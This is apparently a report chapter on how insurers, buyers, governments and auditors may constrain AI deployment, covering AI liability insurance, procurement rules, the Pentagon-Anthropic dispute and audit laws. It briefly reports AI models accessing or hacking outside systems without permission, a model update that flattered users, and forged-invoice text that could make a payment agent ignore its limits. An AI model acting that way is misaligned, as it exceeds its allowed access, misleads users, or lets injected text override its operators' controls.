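Trout and colleagues published their plan for a much larger market in July 2026. They think that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, at least 20 times the highest limit in the table. The plan has eight components:

1. A shared database of AI incidents and near misses.
2. Models of catastrophes that would affect many customers at once.
3. Standards that auditors can check.
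4. Clear and consistent policy wording.
5. Technical testing of customers before the insurer accepts them.
6. Prices based partly on test scores and how much the customer uses AI.
7. Monitoring and safety advice during the policy.
8. Quick incident response, with investigations that feed back into the other components.

The plan's main argument is that claims statistics go out of date too fast to price AI insurance. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy and 64-fold over two years. As agents improve, businesses will use them for more valuable work, so last year's claims may come mostly from jobs that are trivial by comparison.

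AIUC's own data suggest that AI incidents are becoming less frequent per use, while the worst ones are becoming more serious. Each year from 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled and its index of usage grew 4.5-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80% in two years. AIUC warns that the data are noisy. The worst cases went from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer relying on old claims could therefore overestimate how often losses will happen and badly underestimate the largest ones.

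This argument is persuasive for prices, but it also weakens the case for the shared database. If claims data goes out of date within months, pooling it won't produce reliable prices either. The database would still be useful for learning which failures happen and which safeguards stop them, since those lessons should last longer than exact rates.

The 37 authors include four people from AIUC, which would profit from such a market, and others from Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, universities and the RAND Corporation also took part. Only Trout endorses every claim in the report, so the range of contributors doesn't show broad agreement with all of it. The plan depends on competitors sharing data that each would rather keep, and on several components being ready at once. The report's examples, such as crash-test ratings and nuclear plant insurance,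 show that insurers have managed this before, but not that they can do it in four years.

### The AI developers' own cover

The companies that build the most advanced models have far less insurance than they might need. OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS, though it may have bought more since. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle its copyright case, and CSIS says the money came from Anthropic's own balance sheet. Anthropic was also reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements.

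Aon's Kevin Kalinich said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for these companies, meaning insurers won't commit enough money to the risk. Both companies have reportedly explored setting up captives, which are insurers they would own themselves. This would not put an outsider's money at stake unless the captives bought reinsurance. Both also cap what they owe most business customers, so much of the risk passes to the businesses that use their models.

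A $300 million insurance limit is small compared with claims of several billion dollars, so OpenAI's insurers could offer only a small saving for better safety. Leading AI companies have kept releasing models despite having too little insurance to cover their largest potential losses.

### Has a lack of cover stopped a deployment?

CSIS argues that insurance has become "the most important de facto regulator of U.S. AI deployment". It says that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required the insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

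The comparison with tankers depends on ports turning away uninsured ships, whereas a company can usually deploy an AI agent without showing anyone an insurance policy. CSIS doesn't name any AI deployment that stopped because an insurer refused to cover it. It also says that most existing policies are generally agreed to cover AI, and that the exclusions will probably come at future renewals. Its claim that insurance is already the most important regulator is therefore premature. The paper itself mentions a more direct restriction, the Trump administration's use of export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

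Surveys don't show whether a lack of insurance slows companies' use of AI. About 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors, according to Trout and colleagues, but they might have done so even with full insurance. In the Geneva Association's survey, over 90% of businesses said they would value AI cover, yet nearly all were already using generative AI. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large ones believed they already had cover. A company that wrongly believes it is insured won't slow down when its insurer adds an exclusion it doesn't know about.

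AIUC estimates that poor insurance could cost the American economy about $200 billion over a decade. It started with an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI would raise US output by 5.4%, or $1.97 trillion, then varied the country's AI readiness score. Lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.71 removes $154 billion, and raising it to 0.79 adds $51 billion, so the two cases differ by $205 billion. But AIUC chose the lower and higher scores itself, without measuring how much insurance affects readiness, so the estimate is not evidence that insurance has any effect.

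The agreement between CSIS and the blueprint is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI auditors, paid for the CSIS paper, which recommends such auditors. A Fathom employee co-wrote the blueprint, and so did Kalinich, whom the CSIS paper quotes repeatedly.

CSIS could still be right about smaller companies. Suppose a start-up wants to sell an AI agent to hospitals that require suppliers to have $10 million of professional liability insurance. If the start-up's insurer excludes AI and no other insurer offers affordable cover, the start-up loses the sale, even though no law forbids the product. Researchers could look for such cases by following similar companies through their 2027 insurance renewals and comparing those that received an AI exclusion with those that didn't.

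## How companies and governments buy advanced AI

Most large organisations have purchasing rules that determine which products their staff can have, such as a hospital's requirement that its AI suppliers carry insurance. Suppose the transport manager at the logistics company wants an AI agent to book trucks and pay invoices. The manager has a budget and is in a hurry, but several colleagues can refuse the purchase.

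| Stage | Who can refuse | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Head of security | The supplier won't say who can read the company's data |
| Legal review | Company lawyer | The supplier could train its models on confidential contracts |
| Trial on real work | Transport manager | Staff spend longer checking the agent than it saves them |
| Access to company systems | Finance director | The agent could pay a new supplier without anyone's approval |
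| Contract | Procurement officer | The supplier accepts almost no liability |
| Monitoring | Manager responsible for the agent | Mistakes increase after an update |

Suppliers receive so many security questionnaires that they often answer from a template. The answers may be true of the supplier in general but reveal little about the agent being bought. The buyer's head of security can ask for evidence that is harder to reuse, such as an outside auditor's report or a certificate under an AI agent standard such as AIUC-1. An ordinary security audit checks whether outsiders can access the customer's data, but not whether the agent would accept a forged invoice.

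A trial can miss this too. If one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, a trial with 500 invoices has a 78% chance of including no fraud. The company would then learn how much time the agent saves, but almost nothing about how easily criminals could trick it. The company could instead plant 100 forged invoices. If the agent paid none of them, the company could be 95% confident that the agent would pay fewer than about 3% of similar forgeries.

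The company should also test the version it will use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Anthropic's Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial model instead of the one Anthropic makes for government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

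Limits on what the agent can do reduce the damage from mistakes that the trial didn't reveal. Suppose the agent can pay only suppliers already on file, up to $10,000 a day, and a clerk checks the payments each morning. Even a trick that works every time would cost about $10,000 before the clerk noticed. The finance director should set these limits in the payment system, because if they are only in the agent's instructions, text in a forged invoice could cause the agent to ignore them.

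An approval can go out of date when the supplier moves the agent to a new model. The contract should require notice of the change and give the company time to repeat its test with the 100 forged invoices. Under a stricter arrangement for Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it, and the approved model stayed the same until another replaced it.

### Why purchases stall

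Many purchases never get past the trial. In *The GenAI Divide* (2025), Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT found that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for particular tasks, 20% had run a pilot, and only 5% had put one into full use. They attributed this more to tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit the way people worked than to regulation or a lack of skills.

The study is weak evidence for the exact percentages, because it relied on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 managers at conferences. The researchers also work on technology for connecting agents, so they have an interest in the diagnosis. AI agents have improved a lot since the study, so the share reaching full use is probably higher now.

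The study also found that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to an AI model, while staff at more than 90% regularly used personal accounts for work. If the head of security refuses the agent, the transport team may paste invoices into a chatbot at home. The company would then have no contract with the chatbot's supplier, no logs and no limits on how staff use it. A refusal works better if the company offers its staff an approved alternative.

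### What the developers' standard terms leave with the buyer

OpenAI and Anthropic published similar terms for business customers in 2025. Both promised to defend paying customers against claims that their models or outputs infringed copyright and certain other intellectual property rights, with exceptions such as when the customer should have known that an output was infringing. Neither company promised that its model's answers would be correct, and both capped most of their liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

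Suppose the logistics company pays a developer $60,000 a year on such terms. If the agent writes a brochure that copies someone else's text, the developer will probably handle the lawsuit. But if the agent pays a forged invoice for $200,000, the copyright indemnity doesn't cover the loss. The company would have to show that the developer broke the contract, which is hard when the contract doesn't promise accuracy. Even if it succeeded, it could recover only $60,000.

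There is a reasonable case for this division. The developer chose the training data, so it can deal with most copyright problems better than its customers can. The customer sets the payment limits, which largely determine how much a forged invoice costs. But the customer also bears losses from model flaws that it could not have found or fixed.

A customer spending $60,000 a year usually has to accept the standard terms, while one spending $20 million may be able to negotiate a higher cap on the developer's liability for data leaks, longer notice before the developer withdraws a model, and help investigating incidents. A warranty that the system will make no more than a set number of mistakes is harder to get, because one flaw could oblige the developer to pay every customer with that warranty.

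Many companies buy their agents from a smaller firm that builds on a developer's model. That firm can offer better terms than the developer gave it, but it would have to pay the difference itself. The buyer should ask to see the firm's terms with the developer.

### What US agencies have to check

The US government has far more buying power than a logistics company, and it can require the same terms from every supplier. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that set the basic rules for civilian agencies.

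M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, such as refusing someone a benefit. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. If the system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This officer works for the agency that wants the system, just as the officials who review American autonomous weapons work for the department that wants the weapons.

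Memorandum M-25-22 requires agencies buying AI to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and to bar suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent. It also encourages agencies to buy American AI, a preference that Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* describes as an emphasis of the policy.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" and applies to large language models. Agencies must require suppliers to follow the principles that models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers provide documents about the model and its acceptable uses as evidence that they do. An agency can check many factual answers, but people disagree about what counts as neutral, so the agency may have to rely heavily on what the supplier tells it.

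Cloud services that hold federal data also need a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation at the programme's highest level, along with Pentagon approval for controlled but unclassified work. Anthropic had separately obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. These approvals are good evidence that a supplier can protect data, but they are little help in judging whether a model gives good answers or what an agency should use it for.

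### The contract clause that GSA rewrote

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026. Under the first draft, suppliers would have granted the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have overridden a supplier's own safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The draft would also have banned AI components that foreign companies made or controlled.

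Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI provider complied with every part of the clause, although its only agreement with that provider is a set of online terms that it can't negotiate. The company could promise the government unrestricted use and then lose its own access to the AI for breaking the provider's rules.

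The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, wanted GSA to apply the clause to contractors whose AI makes decisions or produces the work they deliver, but not to those whose office software happens to include AI. This distinction is sensible because covering both would take up reviewers' time with products that pose little risk.

GSA's revised draft, published in June, pulled back from the sweeping licence and replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for models from American companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also capped what a supplier would owe for removing its AI if the government ended the contract, and gave the supplier notice and a chance to fix problems before the government could terminate for breach.

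In December 2026 the main federal rules stand as follows:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| M-25-21 and M-25-22, on using and buying AI | In force for agencies, but not for national security systems |
| M-26-04, on "unbiased" AI | In force for purchases of large language models |
| FedRAMP | In force for cloud services that hold federal data |
| GSA's AI clause | Proposed, with a revised draft from June 2026 |

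### Europe's model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can use voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which the European Commission's community of public buyers updated in March 2025. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems.

Under the high-risk version, the supplier must manage risks throughout the contract, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It must also help the buyer explain individual decisions and allow audits. A city that buys software for assessing benefit claims could therefore require the supplier to help explain why the software rejected someone.

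The European clauses mostly cover what the supplier must show, whereas GSA's first draft dealt more with the government's freedom to use what it bought. The European approach is more useful for judging safety. But the clauses don't settle price or liability, so the buyer must negotiate those separately. The clauses are also voluntary, so if a large AI developer refuses audits, a small city would have to go without them or buy from someone else.

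### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The best-documented dispute over an AI supplier's terms began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted a contract with Anthropic that allowed all lawful uses of its model, Claude. The US military had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

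Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His claim about reliability resembles a robot manufacturer's warning that its machine isn't ready for a wet floor, and a buyer should treat such a warning as serious evidence about the product. But Anthropic also said that dropping its limits on these uses would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results might not have resolved the dispute.

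The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about how the military had used Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

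Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, later defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't by itself justify punishing the first one.

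On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours, although their own technical staff may have been satisfied with it.

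### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and won only one case.

| | Northern California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
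| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company also couldn't see how the military was using Claude, so it had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal. She ruled that the government could choose any supplier it liked, but had acted illegally in punishing Anthropic.

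The D.C. Circuit was concerned with future models. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the court's majority held that the company could shape a version to refuse military work. It didn't matter that Anthropic might do so "with noble intentions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority said the Pentagon couldn't avoid the problem by keeping an old model indefinitely.

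Testing would catch a new model that openly refused common military tasks. It might miss one that failed only in rare situations, so the majority's concern has some basis. But testing might miss such failures in any developer's models, and the court's reading of the law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in a brief to the court, saying the ruling threatens all defence contractors.

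On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The California ruling blocks Hegseth's broader ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic and stops civilian agencies from enforcing Trump's order.

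### What the split cost each side

The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, which it had used to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven. By early October it had moved to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had not hampered operations, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Sankar is not neutral, since Palantir is a military contractor and had built Claude into Maven.

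In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, one of a line of Anthropic models offered for finding and fixing security flaws, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. Those parts of the agency seem to have wanted the model. Civilian agencies wanted Mythos too but had no clear guidance from the White House on whether they could use it, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*.

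Anthropic stood to lose far more from the designation than from losing its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $100 million a year on average. It told the California court that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least 20 times as much. The government didn't rebut that estimate. The D.C. Circuit had nevertheless refused in April to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

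### When a buyer can set the terms

A buyer can usually set the terms if it can replace the supplier more easily than the supplier can replace it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. If every leading developer had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own model or try to compel one of the companies.

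A supplier can refuse to allow a use of its product if it can afford to lose the customer. Anthropic could probably afford to lose a $200 million contract. A start-up that gets most of its income from the military is much less likely to be able to afford losing that customer, so it may agree to uses that its own engineers think are unsafe. A buyer should not take a supplier's consent to a use as evidence that the product is ready for it.

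A developer that refuses a buyer stands to lose much more business if that buyer can also drive away its other customers. Few private buyers can do that. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic end in the ordinary way, but chose to use a rarely used law instead. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that sells to the military will have to weigh the possible loss of all its defence-related business before refusing.

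The designation also affected companies that had no part in the argument. A defence contractor that had built Claude into its product had to replace it or lose the work, however well Claude performed. The logistics company could lose its agent's model just as suddenly, through a lawsuit, a change in the developer's terms or a government order. It can prepare by testing a second model on the same invoices and keeping enough trained staff to pay them by hand for a few weeks.

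## Who will be able to block advanced AI

The Pentagon stopped using Claude in 2026, but Anthropic could still sell it to most other customers. A refusal stops a deployment only if the company can't find another way to go ahead. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold private parties liable for other people's misconduct that they could disrupt by refusing to cooperate. An accountant, for example, can make a fraud much harder by refusing to approve a client's accounts.

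Kraakman was writing about wrongdoing, whereas most uses of AI are legal, so an insurer or customer needs a reason of its own to refuse. Extending his idea to legal products gives a test with four conditions. A party controls a deployment if:

1. The deployer needs its consent.
2. It can see how dangerous the system is.
3. It loses something if it misjudges the danger.
4. The deployer has no way round its refusal.

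A party can block an advanced AI system if its consent is required and others can't get around its refusal. Whether it blocks the right systems depends more on what it can find out about them and what it could lose.

| Party | Consent needed | Sees the danger | Loses if wrong | No way round | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet for rich companies | Many states let a robotaxi operator pay claims from its own funds |
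| Reinsurers | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Swiss Re could study Waymo's claims, but an operator's captive may buy no reinsurance |
| Large business buyers | Met for their own sites | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet | GXO tested Digit before committing, but Agility could have sold it to others |
| Government buyers | Met for their own use | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | XTEND won no drone orders in March and came back to compete again |
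| Cloud and distribution platforms | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | A small robotaxi company may need Uber's app, but Waymo also has its own |
| Outside auditors | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet | Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety case, but Aurora's executives decide whether the trucks drive |
| Developers | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met for their own models | California could suspend Cruise only in California, but Cruise itself paused service in other states |

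Reinsurers could become more important than they appear in the table. If several of the largest refused to cover AI agents, many insurers would have to keep the whole risk or exclude it.

Cloud companies can cut off the computing power that a model runs on. Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* argues that companies that carry, host or index other people's material have let American law curb the worst online harms with fairly light regulation. But a cloud company has much less power over a developer that owns data centres or rents from several suppliers, and it loses revenue if it refuses to serve a customer.

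Developers come closest to passing the test, because only they can release their models and they know the most about them. But they may still decide badly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Five predictions

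Insurers will probably constrain small and mid-sized companies more than rich developers. A start-up that can't get the policy a hospital requires loses the sale, while a rich developer can pay claims itself. But insurers examine very large policies much more closely than small ones, so a rich developer that does want insurance may face harder questions. This prediction would be wrong if a leading developer postponed a release because insurers refused to cover it. It would also be wrong if small companies whose insurers excluded AI from their coverage in 2027 kept deploying agents as fast as similar companies without exclusions.

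Platforms that offer developers both insurance and access to customers will probably decide which newcomers can enter the market. Uber can already offer both to robotaxi developers, and an online marketplace could do the same for AI agents. A start-up that has neither would have to meet the platform's conditions. However, a platform that is short of good products can't be too strict, and a popular developer can sell directly to customers. If the robotaxi companies that Uber rejects launch in the same cities about as soon as the ones it accepts, Uber doesn't control who enters the market.

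Other buyers will probably copy some of the terms that a large government buyer sets, because a supplier that has already written the paperwork for one customer can easily offer it to the next. Drones are a precedent, since the Pentagon's list of approved models came to affect which new foreign models civilians could buy. But the terms that spread may have little to do with safety, as the Pentagon mainly demanded fewer restrictions from Anthropic. If GSA adopts its proposed AI clause and state governments and large companies rarely use similar wording two years later, the prediction that other buyers will copy government terms would be wrong.

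Private safety standards will probably spread when several buyers or insurers demand the same one. When property insurers jointly supported Underwriters Laboratories, a manufacturer gained little from looking for a laxer insurer. A company that dislikes the AIUC-1 standard can buy AI cover from an insurer that doesn't require it. Getting competitors to agree is difficult because the first insurer to insist on a strict standard may lose customers. The prediction would be wrong if several large insurers required the same standard for a couple of years and most AI suppliers still ignored it. It would also be weakened if a standard became common with the support of only one insurer.

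The prediction with the worst consequences is that none of these parties will guard against catastrophic risks. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that an AI catastrophe could cost as much. That is more than 50,000 times OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance coverage. An insurer loses no more than its policy limit whether an accident costs $1 billion or $16 trillion, so the worst outcomes barely affect the premium it charges. Customers may not care enough about these risks either, since the victims could be people who never used the model.

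Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks insurance would still help because better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would prevent ordinary losses as well as some catastrophes. This is plausible, but a developer could reduce its ordinary claims to almost nothing and still leave a small chance of disaster. The prediction would be wrong if a leading developer held back a model because an insurer, buyer, platform or auditor objected to a catastrophic risk. A developer's decision to hold back a model on its own initiative, despite the commercial cost, would also be evidence against the prediction.

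### Where software differs from machines

Aurora has to obtain and equip each truck, which gives insurers and regulators months to object before a small fleet becomes a large one. An AI developer can give a new model to all its customers on the same day. If an agent handles a million requests a day, the developer might first send 1% of them to a new version. After one day without a serious error in 10,000 requests, the developer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, only that the error rate is below about one in 3,300. At full scale, a rate of one in 3,300 would produce about 300 serious errors a day.

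Keeping the new version at 1% for 100 days would reduce the bound to three errors a day, if it still made no serious errors. A developer racing its rivals may not want to wait that long. Even so, software produces evidence about common faults far faster than machines do. The ten warehouse robots need a year to log 20,000 hours, but a popular agent could log as many in an afternoon.

Models also change between insurance renewals. Weil proposes insuring the developer's whole operation and requiring a new assessment after certain events, such as a new frontier training run or the appearance of abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. The existing policy would cover smaller updates. The contract would have to require the developer to tell the insurer before a major change, because a right to cancel with 30 days' notice is little use when a model reaches everyone in a day.

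The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how the model works, so anyone can download and run it, and no seller can refuse a dangerous customer or withdraw a faulty version. A hospital can still reject an agent built on the model, and the hospital's insurer can refuse to cover it, but a criminal can use the model without a buyer or an insurer. The developer's insurer would therefore have to object before the model is published. Weil would also require a new assessment when a developer moves to open weights, but that wouldn't cover a foreign developer outside the scheme.

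Finally, a fault in one AI model can affect customers across industries at once, rather than a single fleet of robotaxis. Turning away one careless customer does little to protect an insurer if all its other customers use the same flawed model. The insurer would need to examine the model's developer, with whom it may have no contract. Fixes can spread just as quickly if the developer controls the model, as when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model's answers too flattering.

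### Requiring developers to have insurance

Weil wants the law to require AI developers to buy liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess each developer's models, safety tests and deployments, then set a premium and conditions. A developer that found the premium too high would have to change its practices or slow down.

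This would make an insurer's consent necessary and close the easiest way around it. But the minimum coverage has to be high enough to give the insurer a reason to examine the system closely. A robotaxi insurer that risks only $30,000 per injured person in Texas has little reason to study the software. A minimum so high that no insurer would offer it would amount to a ban. Weil argues that insurers can insure a new technology without past claims, because they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. They could charge more when they were unsure of the risk, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to evaluate.

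Trout, whose model compares how much insurance reduces harm with how much it encourages carelessness, prefers a narrower insurance requirement. It would apply to a few leading developers and concentrate on catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, these developers would all buy cover from one specialised, customer-owned mutual. Trout would also bar pure captives, so that a developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself.

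A single mutual insurer can't lose customers to a laxer one, and its members have a reason to worry about each other's safety because they help pay for each other's accidents. The main drawback is that the developers would own the insurer that judges them. They might all prefer lenient conditions, especially for practices they have in common.

Weil suggests another way to share losses, based on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that can require every licensed reactor's operator to contribute money after an accident at any one of them. Suppose an AI developer with $20 billion causes $60 billion of harm. The victims would normally recover at most $20 billion. If four other developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion, the victims could recover everything. Those four would want to prevent such an accident, but they would need some right to inspect their rival, and the rival would probably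 resist.

A government backstop can pay for losses beyond what private companies can afford. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Trout would instead use an industry mutual to cover catastrophes. Trout's plan is more likely to change what the richest developers do, since they can already pay for routine losses themselves.

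The American backstop for terrorism limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. A similar scheme for AI would help victims, but it can make developers less careful if they expect the government to pay, a problem Trout calls charity hazard. The government could reduce it by charging developers for the backstop, with higher charges for riskier practices.

Weil wants courts to account for losses that nobody could pay by awarding punitive damages after near misses. If a practice leads to 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, adding $1 billion to the damages for each near miss would make the developer pay for the average harm while it still had the money. But a court would struggle to estimate that ratio, and a developer would have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

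### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but no law requires them to. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each company should have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

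Under the schedule the White House announced on 3 December, each company is due to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committee should aim to meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

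The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a sensible priority because, by the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own.

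The accord sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text suggests that governments may later turn its steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

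None of the four layers gives the auditor the power to stop a release, so for now these auditors can only advise. Their reports could still matter, because directors who were warned in writing will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. It would help outsiders to know whether each auditor can publish its findings and whether it sees a model before or after release.

### Compulsory audits and licensed verifiers

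In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The yearly audits begin in 2028. Developers must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law also has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

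NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. A developer that promises little could therefore pass easily. UL 4600 has a similar weakness, since it lets whoever writes a safety case define acceptable risk. New York planned a similar audit requirement but dropped it after negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

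The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would make auditors judge the framework itself. Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

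The bill defines protection as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident, of certain kinds, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. A verifier might therefore have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a biological attack. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

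States are trying milder versions. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a developer in court without protecting it completely. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability, but it failed. Virginia is studying the idea.

### Auditors chosen and paid by developers

Weil objects to these schemes mainly because the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier. A strict verifier may lose the client to a lenient one. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop for a favourable rating.

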